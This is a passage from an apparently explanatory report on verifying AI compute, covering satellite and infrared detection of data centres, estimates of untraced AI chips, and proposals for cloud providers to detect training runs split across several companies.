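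Satellite images are also useful for checking what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found inconsistencies. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how a site's visible signs diminish with its size. Their baseline this time is the equipment found on ordinary commercial buildings.

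| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Very, for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or office block |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | Similar units serve 43% of US commercial buildings |

An image classifier by Joshua Clymer detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to determine the size limit for detection precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

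Infrared images can show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day because their chips never stop. Satellite Vu, which sells infrared images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its 3.5-metre resolution images reveal when a data centre starts up, often before the owner announces it. Heat does not show what the chips are computing, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that ordinary satellite images can even distinguish AI data centres from others.

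### The chance of finding a secret site

Nobody has measured how often such a search would find a site whose owner is trying to hide it. The published estimates mostly start from the number of chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which 15.7 million could be traced to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace much of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They would expect a search to find most sites with 10,000 H100s or more if the owners made no effort to hide them. If the owners did try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

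Other writers are more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* discusses a proposed agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips under this agreement. Rodriguez and Cox say about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures come from the same proposal, so neither confirms the other. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the planners say they are still substantially uncertain about secret projects.

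Even the missing 1.5%, about 300,000 chips, could matter. If these chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their rated speed, together they could perform 10^25 operations in about a day. But they would probably be scattered among many owners, and someone would have to gather them without attracting attention.

Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding an undeclared site would together find it 88% of the time. The real gain from combining methods would be smaller, because a builder who tries to hide a site from satellites will probably also try to hide it from the utility and keep it out of chip records.

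Workers are harder to plan for, because any of them could talk about the site. OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. Baker and colleagues would also ask the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment for their records and send inspectors to suspicious sites. At declared sites, they would check the building's design for hidden rooms that could house an undeclared cluster.

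### One run across several providers

A developer could hide a large training run without a secret building by renting chips from several cloud companies and dividing the run among them, so that each company sees only a customer with a job of ordinary size. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank transfer into payments below the reporting limit.

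The jobs in a split run can happen in sequence, each continuing from the partly trained model the last one produced, or at the same time, exchanging updates. Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could detect both patterns by pooling records they mostly collect already.

| Record | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Number and type of chips rented, and for how long | The most computing the job could have done |
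| Data rate between servers | Whether the chips could train a large model together |
| Data entering and leaving the cluster | Whether separate jobs exchange updates |
| Identity of the customer | Which jobs to add together |

One proposal assumes that fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs. These companies would report big jobs to one another or to a central body, using codes in place of customers' names.

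The proposed check has two steps. First, each provider compares a job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and data rate between servers. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it to be training. Any other job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. Second, the central body adds up each customer's jobs from both groups. It combines jobs that follow one another, and parallel jobs if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total number of operations or the combined speed is too high, inspectors examine the jobs more closely.

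Suppose the reporting limit is 10^26 operations and a customer divides a run of that size into ten equal jobs at ten providers. Each job is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit. Seferis and Fist suggest a first-step threshold of about 10^24, so all ten jobs would enter the second step, where they add up to 10^26.

The speed limit is meant to catch runs cut into much smaller pieces. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a leading model would take at least three years to train without exceeding it, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 operations, the limit would be about 10^18 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of 1,000 H100s. A customer who wants to finish sooner has to exceed this speed, however small the pieces are.

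A limit of 1,000 H100s would also flag honest customers, such as a company that serves a popular chatbot from rented chips. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect few customers of that size and would rather inspect too often than miss a run. They also argue that someone disguising a training run can add activity to it but cannot reduce the computing, speed or data rate the run needs, so it would still be flagged.

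The honest chatbot company is also among them, and someone has to tell the two apart. The scheme therefore depends on each provider recognising training. Classifiers do this well for familiar work but less reliably when training is disguised in new ways. Ansari adds that they are less accurate when a run is split between several providers.

Parallel jobs can be detected by the traffic between their sites. In the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, developers trained models of up to a billion parameters at separate locations with about 500 times less communication than usual. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the same reduction would still leave about 23 terabytes of traffic a day in each direction. The exchanges would also happen at regular intervals, which makes them easier to recognise.

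Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parts of a run can train nearly independently, exchanging almost no data. Researchers have trained parts of small models separately and combined them at the end, but it is unclear whether this would work for the largest models. MIRI, an institute that advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, has proposed an agreement that would add other means of detection to the cloud companies' records. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a secret distributed operation would very probably be discovered under that agreement.

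The sums are also wrong if the central body doesn't know that several customers are really one. Ansari describes proposals to make cloud companies check who ultimately owns a customer, as banks do, and to count chip-hours to give a warning well before a customer reaches the legal threshold. Neither measure covers chips that a developer owns, or a provider in a country that doesn't share its records. Seferis and Fist consider getting governments to cooperate on this the main obstacle. They have not tried their method on real or simulated records, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

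The thresholds would also need regular revision. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today might take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Each time the central body lowered its thresholds to keep up, more honest customers would exceed them.
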